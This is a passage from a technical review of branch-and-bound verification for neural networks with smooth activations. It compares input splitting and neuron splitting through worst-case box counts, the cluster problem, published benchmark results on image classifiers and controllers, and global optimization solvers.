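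The running example also shows why every relevant neuron needs refining. Suppose the verifier cuts only the neuron with pre-activation s and leaves the interval of 2s at [-2, 2]. The lower line for tanh(2s) then cannot rise, so the piece containing s = 0.770 has a bound no higher than -0.597, although the true output at that point is about -0.38. This limit remains however many pieces the verifier cuts s into, so it can never prove h > -0.58.

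VeriNet, as published, would do this. Its impact score for the neuron with pre-activation 2s is zero, while the score for s shrinks with every cut but never reaches zero, so VeriNet would always choose s. It also does not update the intervals of other neurons in the same layer.

Henriksen and Lomuscio claim completeness only for ReLU networks. Their proof relies on a ReLU never needing a second split, so the search must run out of neurons to split. A neuron that has been passed over will be split once the others have no error left. With sigmoid or tanh, the others always have some error left, so the rule for choosing neurons would need a separate guarantee that it doesn't pass over any neuron forever.

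Soundness needs no such guarantee, because VeriNet returns "safe" only after proving every branch.

### The worst case for input splitting

The termination argument also gives a count. If the region has edges of length W and every box must shrink to width √(m/C), each edge needs R = W√(C/m) pieces, and the total is

(W√(C/m))^d

boxes. Bisection produces only powers of two, so the true number of pieces per edge may be up to twice R.

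The following table gives the count for three values of R. The last one, 21, is the value for the running example.

| Input dimension d | R = 2 | R = 4 | R = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 441 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 | 4.1 million |
| 12 | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 7.4 × 10^15 |
| 784 | 10^236 | 10^472 | about 10^1037 |

A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 inputs. Even halving each of them once is out of the question.

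The margin matters more as the dimension grows. Halving the margin multiplies the count by 2^(d/2), which is 2 for two inputs, 64 for twelve and about 10^118 for 784. A larger network affects the count through C, which adds up the errors of all the neurons. Doubling C has the same effect as halving the margin.

Dym (2020), in *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization*, writes that exponential growth with dimension seems unavoidable for branch and bound because minimizing a function over a cube is NP-hard. NP-hardness alone does not prove exponential growth, and the usual argument also assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI said that its models had generated a proof that this hypothesis is false, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The table therefore describes only the worst case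 for this search and does not limit what a different algorithm might achieve.

### Most boxes pass early

The worst case assumes that h is close to 0 everywhere. Usually h is close to 0 only in a small part of the region, and elsewhere a large box can pass. If the minimum of h on a box is 100 times m, that box can be ten times as wide as the smallest ones.

*Optimization and Abstraction* gives an example with a network that computes the exclusive or of two inputs, each between 0.3 and 0.7. Charon fails to verify the whole square, so it cuts the square in half. It verifies one half immediately and the other after one more cut, so three boxes are enough.

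In the running example with ten inputs, the worst-case formula gives 21^10, or about 17 trillion, boxes. The actual search needed ten leaves, because every box with at least one coordinate confined to [-1, 0] passed immediately.

That changes as the number of inputs grows, because each coordinate then has less influence on the mean. With the best lines, a box with s at most 0.9797 passes regardless of its other coordinates. One negative coordinate limits s to 1 - 1/d, which is below this threshold for up to 49 inputs. Up to that point, the number of leaves grows linearly, reaching 44 at d = 49.

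With 100 inputs, one negative coordinate lowers the maximum of s only to 0.99, and two lower it to 0.98, which just misses. A box then needs either a third negative coordinate or enough positive ones to raise the lower end of the range:

| Coordinates confined to [-1, 0] | Coordinates in [0, 1] needed to pass | Boxes the verifier has to split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 88 |
| 1 | 80 | 3,240 |
| 2 | 66 | 50,116 |
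| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is much larger than the first because the negative coordinate can come at any point in the sequence of cuts. After p positive cuts and one negative cut, there are p + 1 different boxes, and with two negative cuts there are (p + 1)(p + 2)/2.

The verifier splits 53,444 boxes in total and ends with 53,445 leaves. So ten times as many inputs require over 5,000 times as many leaves. That is far worse than linear growth, and far better than the 2^100, or about 10^30, boxes it would take to halve every coordinate. (These counts are original calculations, and they assume that the verifier cuts the longest edge and finds the best lines.)

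The count eventually grows exponentially with d, because about 2% of a box's d coordinates must be negative. For very large d, the count doubles with roughly every eight additional inputs. Splitting the neuron 2s once still proves the property with two leaves.

The order in which the verifier visits these boxes doesn't change the leaf count of a proof, because a proof has to cover all of them. If the property is false, though, the order can greatly change how many boxes the verifier visits, because the search ends at the first counterexample. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* describes Oliva, a verifier for ReLU networks that first visits the subproblems most likely to contain a violation. Oliva ran up to 80 times as fast as existing methods, and the speedup was greatest on false properties.

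Box counts are also an imperfect guide to running time. In *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization*, Puranik and Sahinidis (2017) tested general-purpose optimization solvers with and without methods that shrink a box before splitting it. Without these methods, which take time to run, the solver BARON explored 261% to 1,180% more boxes, depending on the test library, but took only 47% to 75% longer.

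### The cluster problem

Boxes near the minimum have to be small, and the number the search needs depends on how quickly the error falls with w. Researchers in global optimization, who use branch and bound to minimize functions, have studied this since the 1990s. They call it the cluster problem because the search can get stuck on a large cluster of tiny boxes around the minimum.

Wechsung, Schaber and Barton (2013), in *The cluster problem revisited*, define the convergence order of a bounding method as the exponent β in

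(true minimum on the box) - (computed bound) ≤ Kw^β.

Bounding each neuron separately, without tracking dependencies between neurons, has order 1. Linear bound propagation through smooth activations has order 2, by the argument that gave Cw². The margin m in verification corresponds to the tolerance ε in optimization, where the search stops when the bound is within ε of the best value found.

Suppose that h has a single minimum inside the region, and that its output at distance r from the minimum is about m + λr²/2. Within a distance of about √(2m/λ), the output is still of order m. A first-order method needs boxes of width about m/K in this neighborhood, so it takes on the order of √m/m = 1/√m boxes along each axis and (1/m)^(d/2) in total. A second-order method needs boxes of width √(m/K). This width and the neighborhood's radius both scale as √m, so the number of boxes there does not depend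 on m.

Farther out, the second-order method can double the width of its boxes each time the distance doubles, so each doubling requires about the same number of boxes. The number of doublings grows only like log(1/m). This sketch is consistent with the results of Wechsung and colleagues, who count the boxes close to the minimum, and of Dym, who gives log(1/ε) for the whole search.

The following table shows the difference for the one-input function h = tanh(s) - tanh(2s). It compares bisection of [0, 1] using the best lines with the simpler method of bounding tanh(s) and tanh(2s) separately. The simpler method has an advantage here because each of its intervals is as wide as possible, whereas bisection would need more intervals.

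| Property | Margin | Leaves with linear bounds | Intervals with separate bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| h > -0.31 | 0.0097 | 3 | 24 |
| h > -0.301 | 0.0007 | 5 | about 95 |
| h > -0.3003 | 0.000017 | 9 | about 640 |

From the first row to the last, the margin falls by a factor of almost 600. The linear bounds need three times as many pieces and the separate bounds need about 27 times as many. (These figures are original calculations as well.)

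Even with second-order convergence, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the dimension d. Wechsung and colleagues show that the growth also depends on the size of K relative to λ₁, the smallest curvature of the function at its minimum. If K is at most λ₁/8, one box covers the critical region in any dimension. If K is at most λ₁/4, 1 + 2d boxes are enough, and up to 3λ₁/8 the number is 1 + 2d². Once K exceeds 9λ₁/4, their bound grows exponentially with d. Tighter lines may therefore change how the count grows with dimension, rather than only reducing it by a constant factor.

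These thresholds assume that the minimum is at the center of a box. If it falls on a corner shared by several boxes, as many as 2^d of them contain it. Similarly, in the last row of the table above, the minimum is very close to a cut at 0.53125, and the verifier ends up with four intervals of the smallest width around it. One small interval should be enough if it is centered on the minimum, because K is then about 0.09 and λ₁/8 is about 0.21.

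The cluster problem is also milder when the worst input is at a corner of the region and the output rises steadily in every direction from there. The output at distance r is then about m plus a multiple of r, so even a first-order method can use boxes whose width grows in proportion to r, and the number of boxes grows only like log(1/m). The original running example is of this kind, since its minimum is at the corner where all inputs equal 1. *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization* similarly concludes that first-order bounds may be enough for constrained problems in general, under certain conditions.

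ReLU networks are at a disadvantage under input splitting. On an interval of width w centered at 0, the standard ReLU relaxation with lower line z/2 has a gap of w/4, which is proportional to w rather than w². Input splitting therefore converges only to first order wherever a kink passes close to a near-violation. Smooth activations never become exactly linear, but their smoothness helps when the verifier splits inputs.

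### Counting pre-activation splits

For neuron splits, the exponent is the number of neurons the verifier has to refine. If it cuts the intervals of r neurons into k₁, k₂, …, k_r pieces, it creates at most

k₁ × k₂ × … × k_r

subproblems. The input dimension does not appear in this formula. It can still have an indirect effect, since more inputs often mean wider pre-activation intervals.

The number of pieces per neuron follows from the gap law. Suppose that each of the r neurons has an interval of width w, affects the output with a coefficient of size a, and may use up an equal share of the margin. Cutting the interval into k equal pieces reduces the neuron's error to about aM(w/k)²/8, which has to be at most m/r. That gives

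k = w√(arM/(8m)).

Each neuron needs more pieces as r grows, because its share of the margin shrinks. For example, take tanh neurons with intervals of [-1, 1], a = 1 and a margin of 0.1. If the verifier always cuts at 0 and then divides both sides equally, the counts are:

| Neurons to refine | Pieces per neuron | Subproblems for tanh | Subproblems for ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 7,776 | 32 |
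| 20 | 10 | 10^20 | about 1 million |

This is an original worst-case estimate, and like the count for inputs, it is pessimistic because many subproblems are verified before all r neurons have been refined. Cutting one neuron may also tighten the bounds on others through the constraint it adds. Still, with 20 neurons, the smooth network needs up to 10^14 times as many subproblems as the ReLU network, because each cut only reduces a neuron's error instead of removing it.

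In the formulas for both kinds of split, the base contains 1/√m and the exponent is the number of quantities to refine. Input splitting has d in the exponent and the size of the network in the base. Neuron splitting does the reverse, so it has the advantage when a few neurons account for most of the error in a network with many inputs.

### First-layer cuts and the number of inputs

The product counts every combination of pieces, but some combinations contain no inputs. For first-layer neurons, the number of combinations that contain inputs depends on d.

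Each cut of a first-layer neuron is a hyperplane in the input space. By a classical result in geometry, n hyperplanes divide d-dimensional space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n hyperplanes. In the plane, for example, the first line creates two regions, and every further line adds one more region than the number of lines it crosses. That gives 1 + n + n(n - 1)/2. If n is at most d, the sum is the full 2^n. If n is much larger than d, it grows only like n^d.

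A neuron with k pieces has k - 1 parallel cuts, which never cross one another. For r such neurons, the number of nonempty regions is at most the sum of C(r, i)(k - 1)^i for i from 0 to d. When d is at least r, this equals k^r, the same as the product. With 20 neurons the limits are:

| Input dimension d | One cut per neuron | Nine cuts per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 211 | 15,571 |
| 5 | 21,700 | 9.5 × 10^8 |
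| 12 | 910,596 | 4.2 × 10^16 |
| 20 or more | 1,048,576 | 10^20 |

With two inputs, the number of subproblems falls from 10^20 to under 16,000. For images, the limit rarely helps, because the number of inputs, d, is usually larger than the number of first-layer neurons the verifier can split in the time available.

The verifier benefits only if it detects the empty subproblems, and it still spends time on each one before discarding it. Updating the other neurons' intervals after a cut avoids some of this work, because a planned split point may fall outside the new interval. The limit also assumes that all branches use the same cuts; if they don't, n has to include the cuts from every branch. The limit does not apply to deeper neurons, whose cuts are curved surfaces that can divide the input region into more pieces than hyperplanes would.

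Even with few inputs and perfect detection of empty subproblems, neuron splits can be the worse choice. In the earlier two-input network, the weight vectors of the 100 first-layer neurons are evenly spaced around the circle. Cutting every neuron at 0 draws 50 distinct lines through the origin, since neurons with opposite weights share a line. These lines divide the square into 100 wedges, far fewer than the 2^100 combinations the product formula allows. In each wedge, all 100 intervals are half as wide as before. Bisecting both inputs also halves every interval, but creates only four boxes.

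## What have experiments on image classifiers measured?

Image classifiers have 784 inputs for MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of handwritten digits, and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Experiments on them therefore show what pre-activation splitting achieves when there are too many inputs to bisect each one.

In most of these experiments, researchers take a trained network and a set of test images, let every pixel change by up to ε, and count the images for which the verifier proves that the label stays the same. They also attack each image with a gradient search for a counterexample. The number of images that survive the attack is an upper bound on the count, because a sound verifier cannot prove a false property. The true maximum may be lower, since an attack can miss counterexamples.

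### VeriNet on sigmoid and tanh

In 2020, Henriksen and Lomuscio tested VeriNet on a sigmoid network and a tanh network for MNIST, with 3,000 hidden neurons and a time limit of one hour. They varied ε from 0.005 to 0.03, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The baseline was DeepPoly, which does not split. It also does not search for counterexamples, so they compared only how many images each tool proved safe.

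Henriksen and Lomuscio also ran VeriNet with splitting switched off, which separates the effect of its lines from that of its splits. VeriNet proved significantly more images safe than DeepPoly, and they think the least-area lines are the most likely reason. They plot the results as curves and give no exact counts, so the size of each effect is hard to determine. The comparison slightly favors VeriNet, because DeepPoly guards against floating-point rounding errors and VeriNet does not.

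### GenBaB on MNIST

Shi and colleagues give exact counts for a similar comparison. They tested eight MNIST networks on the first 100 test images, with ε from 0.012 to 0.015 for sigmoid and from 0.002 to 0.006 for tanh. In the table, "fixed lines" is plain CROWN, and "optimized lines" is alpha-beta-CROWN without branch and bound. GenBaB adds neuron splits to the optimized lines.

| Network | Fixed lines | Optimized lines | GenBaB | Ceiling |
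|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 53 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 63 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid 9×100 | 49 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid, convolutional | 65 | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| tanh 6×100 | 18 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| tanh 6×200 | 24 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| tanh 9×100 | 44 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| tanh, convolutional | 55 | 69 | 75 | 98 |

Splitting helped on six of the eight networks, but optimizing the lines helped much more. Across all eight, optimizing the lines raised the number of images proved from 371 to 553, and splitting then raised it to 585. The attack failed on another 181 images, but they remained unproved.

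Shi and colleagues also ran VeriNet on the six fully connected networks. On the three sigmoid networks it verified 65, 81 and 56 images, about as many as alpha-beta-CROWN did without splitting. On the three tanh networks it verified only 31, 30 and 16, fewer than DeepPoly's 38, 39 and 18, even though VeriNet used splitting and had outperformed DeepPoly in the 2020 experiment. One possible reason is that least-area lines do not always give the best output bound. VeriNet has no results for the convolutional networks because it needs a commercial linear programming solver, and the vendor declined to provide an academic license.

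### More proofs than the attack allows

The comparison also includes the counterexample-guided method from *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*. It reportedly verified 96 images on the sigmoid 9×100 network, compared with 62 for GenBaB. However, the attack found counterexamples for all but 92 images, so at least four of the 96 proofs are wrong if both papers used the same network, images and ε.

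The attack is more trustworthy than the proof, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on the altered image, while a proof is only as reliable as the verifier's mathematics and code. Shi and colleagues conclude that the result is probably not fully valid and note that *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) reports the same problem, but they do not identify the cause.

The method's counts on the other three sigmoid networks are 65, 75 and 63, below both the ceilings and GenBaB's counts of 71, 83 and 92. They may still be wrong, because whatever caused the false proofs on one network may have affected the others.

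The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, resolves such conflicts in the same way. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organizers run the network on it. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. In 2026 the organizers tightened the check, so a counterexample now refutes another tool's "safe" verdict only if it violates the property in a fixed reference run without numerical tolerance.

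### GenBaB on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 experiment that compared rules for choosing neurons and split points also included the same verifier without splits. GenBaB made large gains over it:

| Network | Optimized lines, no splits | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 58 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 24 |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 43 | 64 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 39 | 50 |
| tanh 4×100 | 25 | 49 |
| tanh 6×100 | 6 | 10 |
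| GeLU 4×100 | 44 | 82 |
| GeLU 4×200 | 33 | 65 |
| GeLU 4×500 | 27 | 39 |

These gains look much bigger than those on MNIST, partly because the CIFAR-10 experiment left out the easy images and the impossible ones. Removing the same kinds of images from the MNIST results leaves about 395, of which the verifier proved 46% without splits and 54% with them. On the six sigmoid and tanh networks for CIFAR-10, the proportion rose from 26% to 43%. Splitting still helped more on CIFAR-10, adding about 16 percentage points compared with 8 on MNIST.

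The gain shrinks as networks get wider. For GeLU it falls from 38 images with 100 neurons per layer to 12 with 500, and for sigmoid from 30 to 8. This fits the worst-case count for neuron splits, which grows exponentially with the number of neurons that need refining.

The benefit of splitting extends beyond small, fully connected networks. Shi and colleagues also trained a GeLU network with two residual blocks, in which some connections skip layers, and splitting raised the number of verified images from 24 to 74 at ε = 2/255.

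The two verifiers did not use the same amount of computation. Without splits, the verifier stops after one round of bounding and can't use the rest of the 300 seconds, while GenBaB keeps splitting until time runs out. The experiment measures how much the extra time helps when it is used for neuron splits, but it does not compare neuron splits with other uses of that time.

Shi and colleagues plot how many properties each method has proved by a given time. They avoid comparing average running times because a stronger verifier also proves harder properties, which take longer, so its average can be worse even if it is just as fast on the easy ones. They ran everything on a single GTX 1080 Ti, an old graphics card, and a newer one could process more subproblems within the same time limit.

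### When the initial bounds are too loose

Splitting did not improve the results on two of the MNIST networks, sigmoid 9×100 and tanh 6×100. Shi and colleagues say that the initial bounds on the remaining images were typically too loose, possibly because the networks were not trained for robustness. They trained their own CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial examples, because networks with ordinary training are so sensitive to small changes that they can be verified only for a much smaller ε.

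A simple calculation shows why loose bounds are such a problem. Suppose that 100 neurons contribute equally to the error and that each split removes three quarters of one neuron's contribution. If the initial bound falls short of zero by 10% of the total error, each path through the search needs 14 splits, which gives up to 16,384 subproblems. If it falls short by 50%, each path needs 67 splits, and the number of subproblems can reach 1.5 × 10^20. (This ignores any help from the split constraints.)

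In a deep network, the later layers tend to have the loosest intervals because errors build up from layer to layer. GenBaB does not update those intervals after an earlier split, so it has to split the later neurons individually.

A larger ε makes the initial bounds looser too. Shi and colleagues tested three values on 4×100 networks for CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the number of verified images without splits and then with GenBaB:

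| Activation | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 → 58 | 33 → 56 | 16 → 37 |
| tanh | 25 → 49 | 15 → 26 | 11 → 19 |
| GeLU | 44 → 82 | 39 → 65 | 34 → 35 |

The sigmoid count without splits rises from 28 to 33 when ε doubles, which suggests that the columns use different images or networks. Comparing the gains is therefore safer than comparing the counts.

As ε grows, the gain for GeLU falls from 38 images to 26 and then to 1, while sigmoid still gains 21 at the largest ε. Saturation may explain the difference, because it limits the relaxation gap for sigmoid and tanh, while GeLU's gap keeps growing as the interval widens. A larger ε may also push more intervals outside the range of GenBaB's table of split points. Many of the remaining GeLU images may have counterexamples that the attack missed, and no verifier could prove those images robust.

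### Networks that mix several nonlinearities

GenBaB's most dramatic results are on vision transformers, but they provide little evidence about smooth activations because these transformers use ReLU instead of GeLU. Shi and colleagues tested it on four small transformers for CIFAR-10. Without splits, the verifier proved 22 properties across all four, and GenBaB proved 242 out of a possible 300. Splitting only the ReLUs was enough to prove 235. Also splitting the other nonlinearities, such as products, divisions and exponentials, added seven.

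LSTMs are a better test because the ones used contain sigmoids, tanhs and products but no ReLUs. Splitting raised the total across one MNIST LSTM and two CIFAR-10 LSTMs from 107 to 118, with an upper bound of 298.

The pattern is similar on the 2023 competition's power-grid benchmark, which does not involve images. The network takes the power demands on an electricity grid as input and outputs a plan for running the power plants. The verifier must prove that the plan satisfies constraints such as the balance between generation and demand, and these constraints add further nonlinearities.

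An attack found a counterexample for one of the 23 properties, leaving 22 that might be provable. The verifier proved 16 without splitting, 21 when it could split only ReLUs (using GenBaB's own rule for choosing neurons), and all 22 when it could split every nonlinearity. ReLU splits account for five of the six additional proofs. These splits may help more because a single split removes a ReLU's relaxation error entirely, but a difference of a few properties on one benchmark is weak evidence for a general rule.

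### Results since GenBaB

A 2026 experiment again shows the value of better initial bounds. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* adds joint constraints on small groups of neurons to the verifier Marabou. It uses a score adapted from GenBaB's BBPS to choose which neurons to bound together before the search starts, and leaves the search itself unchanged.

On an MNIST network with three sigmoid layers, six leaky ReLU layers and one ReLU layer, this raised the number of solved queries from 18 to 27 out of 36. Adding joint constraints for nearly all neurons solved only 18, the same as adding none. The benchmark is narrow because all 36 queries concern the same test image, at four values of ε, and the network has only 280 hidden neurons.

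Competition results are harder to interpret. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which includes GenBaB, finished first among 13 tools in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that it also won the previous year. These wins show that the whole verifier is strong, but not how much splitting smooth activations contributed, because the final score combines many benchmarks and the tools differ in their bounding methods, attacks and hardware.

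PyRAT, which finished third in both years, splits inputs on smaller networks and problems. Kaulen and colleagues say it switches to neuron splits on larger ReLU networks. Its developers presumably chose these settings because they performed well, but the description of neuron splits covers only ReLU.

### The missing input-splitting baseline

None of the baselines in GenBaB's experiments bisects the inputs of these networks. Only VeriNet and the method with the disputed result split sigmoid or tanh neurons, and the others don't split these networks at all. The results show that splitting neurons is better than not splitting, but not that it is better than splitting inputs. The argument against input splitting for image classifiers relies on the large number of input dimensions and on older experiments with ReLU networks.

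The main evidence on ReLU networks comes from *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, which tested a convolutional MNIST network with 784 inputs and 1,226 ReLUs. Its first test used only easy properties, meaning those that a mixed-integer programming solver could settle within 100 seconds. The best input-splitting method solved some of them but did much worse than the solver, while BaBSR, which splits ReLUs, did better.

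However, the input-splitting method beat four other methods that split ReLUs, which solved none of these properties in 100 seconds. The input-splitting method used linear programs to tighten the intervals throughout the network in every subproblem, whereas BaBSR, the winning method, used looser bounds that took much less time to compute. Part of BaBSR's advantage may therefore come from faster bounding rather than the kind of split.

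In the same paper, the number of inputs varied between 5 and 784 while the rest of the architecture stayed fixed. More inputs made verification harder for almost every method, including ones that split ReLUs, so high dimension is not a problem only for input splitting. The full set of synthetic problems contains only 27 networks, and the paper includes a warning against generalizing from it.

The dimension argument is also weaker for wide networks. Suppose every input contributes equally to the neurons' intervals and every neuron contributes equally to the error. Bisecting one of 3,072 inputs then removes about 0.03% of the error. In a 4×100 network, splitting one of the 400 neurons removes up to 0.19%, about six times as much. In a 4×500 network, splitting one of the 2,000 neurons removes up to 0.04%, only slightly more than bisecting an input.

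A real verifier would split the most influential pixels or neurons, so which method works better depends on how unevenly the error is distributed among them. Running alpha-beta-CROWN on the same sigmoid, tanh and GeLU classifiers, once with input splits and once with neuron splits, would compare the two methods directly.

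## What happens in networks with few inputs?

A neural network that controls a machine often has only a few inputs, such as positions, angles and speeds. Six numbers describe a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane: two coordinates, a tilt angle, and the rates at which these three change. Bisecting the range of each number once produces 64 boxes, which a verifier can bound in a single batch.

Input splits work better for networks with few inputs, according to the estimates used earlier for image classifiers. If the error is spread evenly over d inputs and N neurons, bisecting one input removes about 1/d of it, and splitting one neuron removes at most 3/(4N). Bisecting an input is therefore the better single split when N is greater than about 3d/4, which means at least five neurons for a network with six inputs. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) makes the same two estimates for networks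 with polynomial activations and concludes that input splits tend to work better in low dimension and neuron splits in high dimension.

### Proving that a controller is stable

In their tutorial on alpha-beta-CROWN, Li and colleagues use input splitting to prove that a controller brings a system back to rest. The proof needs a Lyapunov function V that is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else, and that falls by at least a fixed fraction at every time step.

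V only has to decrease within a region V(x) < ρ that the system never leaves. This region is rarely a box, so Li and colleagues take a box around it and prove that, for every state x in the box, either V(x) is at least ρ, or V decreases by the required fraction and the next state is still in the box.

In a small example with a single state variable x, x grows by half at every step without control. The controller subtracts tanh(x), so the next state is 1.5x - tanh(x). We use V(x) = x², ρ = 3.24 and the box [-3, 3], and require V to fall by at least 1% at each step. The magnitude of tanh(x) never exceeds 1, so the controller can't stop large values from growing. V falls by at least 1% only when |x| is below about 1.89.

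Neither alternative, that V falls or that V(x) is at least ρ, holds on the whole box, because V(x) is below ρ near 0 and V rises when x is close to 3. The verifier therefore has to cut the box even if its bounds are exact, and bisection then ends with eight boxes. For x ≥ 0, V falls on [0, 1.5] and [1.5, 1.875], and V(x) is at least ρ on [1.875, 2.25] and [2.25, 3]. These cuts separate states that need different arguments, which tighter linear bounds could not do.

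The resting state is also difficult because V is zero there and stays zero. The margin is therefore zero, so the bound on any box containing that point has to be exact. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance or exclude a small region around the resting state. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) describes a version of alpha-beta-CROWN that favors cuts at the resting state, because the bounds need to be tightest there.

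Smooth activations help near the resting state. If the decrease in V grows like the square of the distance from rest, boxes can widen in proportion to that distance, as they can around an isolated minimum. Each halving of the excluded region's radius then adds roughly the same number of boxes. A ReLU whose kink passes near the resting state needs much smaller boxes along the kink.

### Many operations, few inputs

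In a stability proof, the verifier bounds a function that contains the controller, a model of the physics, and two copies of V, one for the current state and one for the next. In continuous time, the function also contains the gradient of V, which alpha-beta-CROWN computes by adding operations to the network. These components add nonlinear operations that a verifier could split, but no inputs.

Li and colleagues treat several other properties in the same way. Barrier functions certify that a system never leaves a safe set, and contraction means that nearby trajectories move closer together. Reachability analysis encloses the states a system can reach. The verifier can also choose control actions by minimizing their predicted cost. The networks in all these problems may use tanh, sigmoid or GeLU. For control problems, Li and colleagues normally bisect inputs, but they mention neuron splitting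 with GenBaB as a further option when bounds stay loose.

The tutorial contains few measurements. Most of its worked examples have between one and three inputs, and the only network whose layers it specifies has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs. The time limit for computing bounds is 360 seconds by default and 30 seconds in one example. The only speed comparison is for the planar quadrotor, where a model trained with the verifier's bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

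*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) splits inputs during training, starting with a grid of boxes that covers the state space. To split a box, the method tries each coordinate and compares the resulting total training loss over the two halves. The verifier can later start from the final set of boxes instead of repeating the search from the original grid. The fivefold speedup therefore measures the effect of a different way of training and doesn't compare input splits with neuron splits.

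Competition benchmarks don't settle the question for smooth activations either. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes stability problems for the planar quadrotor, but the controller is a shallow ReLU network. In the 2026 version that Ladner and colleagues describe, a ReLU network also replaces the equations of motion, so ReLU is the only nonlinearity.

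No published experiment appears to verify the same tanh or sigmoid controller once with input splits and once with neuron splits. *Closing the Loop* comes closest, comparing splitting only the initial states with also splitting the states at later time steps. The preference for input splitting in control therefore rests on the dimension argument and practical success.

### Reduced space and full space

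Researchers in global optimization faced a similar choice before GenBaB. Engineers often train a network on data from a plant or a simulation and then look for the inputs that minimize its output, such as the operating point with the lowest cost. Branch and bound can prove that a solution is optimal to within a tolerance. It discards a box when the lower bound rules out improving on the best solution found so far by more than the tolerance.

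A full-space formulation makes every intermediate value of the network a variable and adds the network's equations as constraints. The running example, h = tanh(2s) - 2 tanh(s), has ten inputs, two pre-activations and two tanh outputs, so its formulation has 14 variables linked by four equations. The solver may branch on any of the 14. Branching on the variable for 2s at 0 is the same pre-activation split that proved h > -0.58.

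A reduced-space formulation substitutes the equations into one another until only the ten inputs remain. The solver branches on those inputs, which is input splitting, and computes the intermediate values as it propagates bounds through the network.

In the relaxed problem, a full-space solver minimizes over all 14 variables at once, while a reduced-space solver minimizes over 10. GenBaB combines features of both, because it splits neurons but minimizes only over the inputs.

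*Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded* (Schweidtmann and Mitsos, 2018) applies the reduced-space formulation to tanh networks. Its solver, MAiNGO, uses McCormick relaxations, which bound each neuron's output below by a convex function of the inputs and above by a concave one. For a weighted sum, the solver builds the lower bound from the convex function where the weight is positive and the concave one where it is negative. It then applies the convex envelope of tanh, the highest convex curve that stays below tanh on the interval, to this lower bound. The upper bound follows by symmetry.

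On [-2, 2], the convex envelope follows tanh from -2 to -0.770 and then a straight line to the right endpoint. In the running example, the envelopes give a lower bound on h of -0.597, the same as the best pair of lines. This is expected, since each envelope contains every useful line, including the best one. But MAiNGO replaces the curved relaxation with a tangent at the center of the box and solves a linear program, rather than minimizing the relaxation directly. At the center of the original box, s = 0 and the tangent is -0.3084 - 0.4693s. Its minimum is -0.778, the same as with least-area lines, so MAiNGO would have to tighten the intervals or split the box to do better.

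### Four problems and two solvers

Schweidtmann and Mitsos tested MAiNGO on four problems and compared it with BARON, a general-purpose global solver that uses the full-space formulation:

- The peaks problem minimizes a network trained to imitate a test function with several local minima.
- The fermentation problem maximizes the yield of gluconic acid by adjusting the concentrations of glucose, biomass and oxygen.
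- The compressor problem divides a flow of air between two compressors to minimize their power consumption.
- The cumene problem maximizes the profit of a chemical plant.

The time limit was 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The table gives MAiNGO's times with tanh envelopes and BARON's fastest time on each problem:

| Problem | Networks | Variables in reduced and full space | MAiNGO, reduced space | MAiNGO, full space | BARON, full space |
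|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks | One layer of 47 neurons | 2 and 101 | 0.44 s | 84 s | 21 s |
| Fermentation | One small network | 3 and 13 | 0.11 s | 0.59 s | 0.44 s |
| Compressors | Two networks, each with two layers of 10 | 1 and 97 | 0.23 s | Unfinished | 25 s |
| Cumene | 14 networks of 10 to 20 neurons | 5 and 794 | Unfinished | Not run | Unfinished |

MAiNGO in reduced space was the fastest on all three problems that at least one solver finished. On the cumene problem, its lower bound rose slowly, while BARON's never improved on its first value. That problem was hard even with only five inputs, probably because the relaxations have to pass through so many networks and equations.

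### What the times compare

BARON was at a disadvantage because it did not support tanh. Schweidtmann and Mitsos had to rewrite tanh using exponentials, and they tried four equivalent formulas. On the peaks problem, BARON took 21 seconds with one formula and failed to finish in 28 hours with another.

Both solvers also ran with each of the four formulas, which removes MAiNGO's advantage from exact tanh envelopes. With every formula, MAiNGO in reduced space was faster on the peaks problem and BARON was faster on the fermentation problem. With one formula, BARON solved the fermentation problem in 0.44 seconds, while MAiNGO took almost four hours. The reduced-space formulation therefore needs good relaxations to be fast, even with only three inputs.

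BARON and MAiNGO also tighten bounds differently and have different code, so a comparison between them can't isolate the effect of the branching variables. Comparing MAiNGO's two formulations is fairer because the solver and the tanh envelopes are the same. The number of iterations helps explain the differences in time:

| Problem | Reduced-space iterations | Full-space iterations |
|---|---|---|
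| Peaks | 207 | 1 |
| Fermentation | 57 | 157 |
| Compressors | 81 | 846,124, unfinished |

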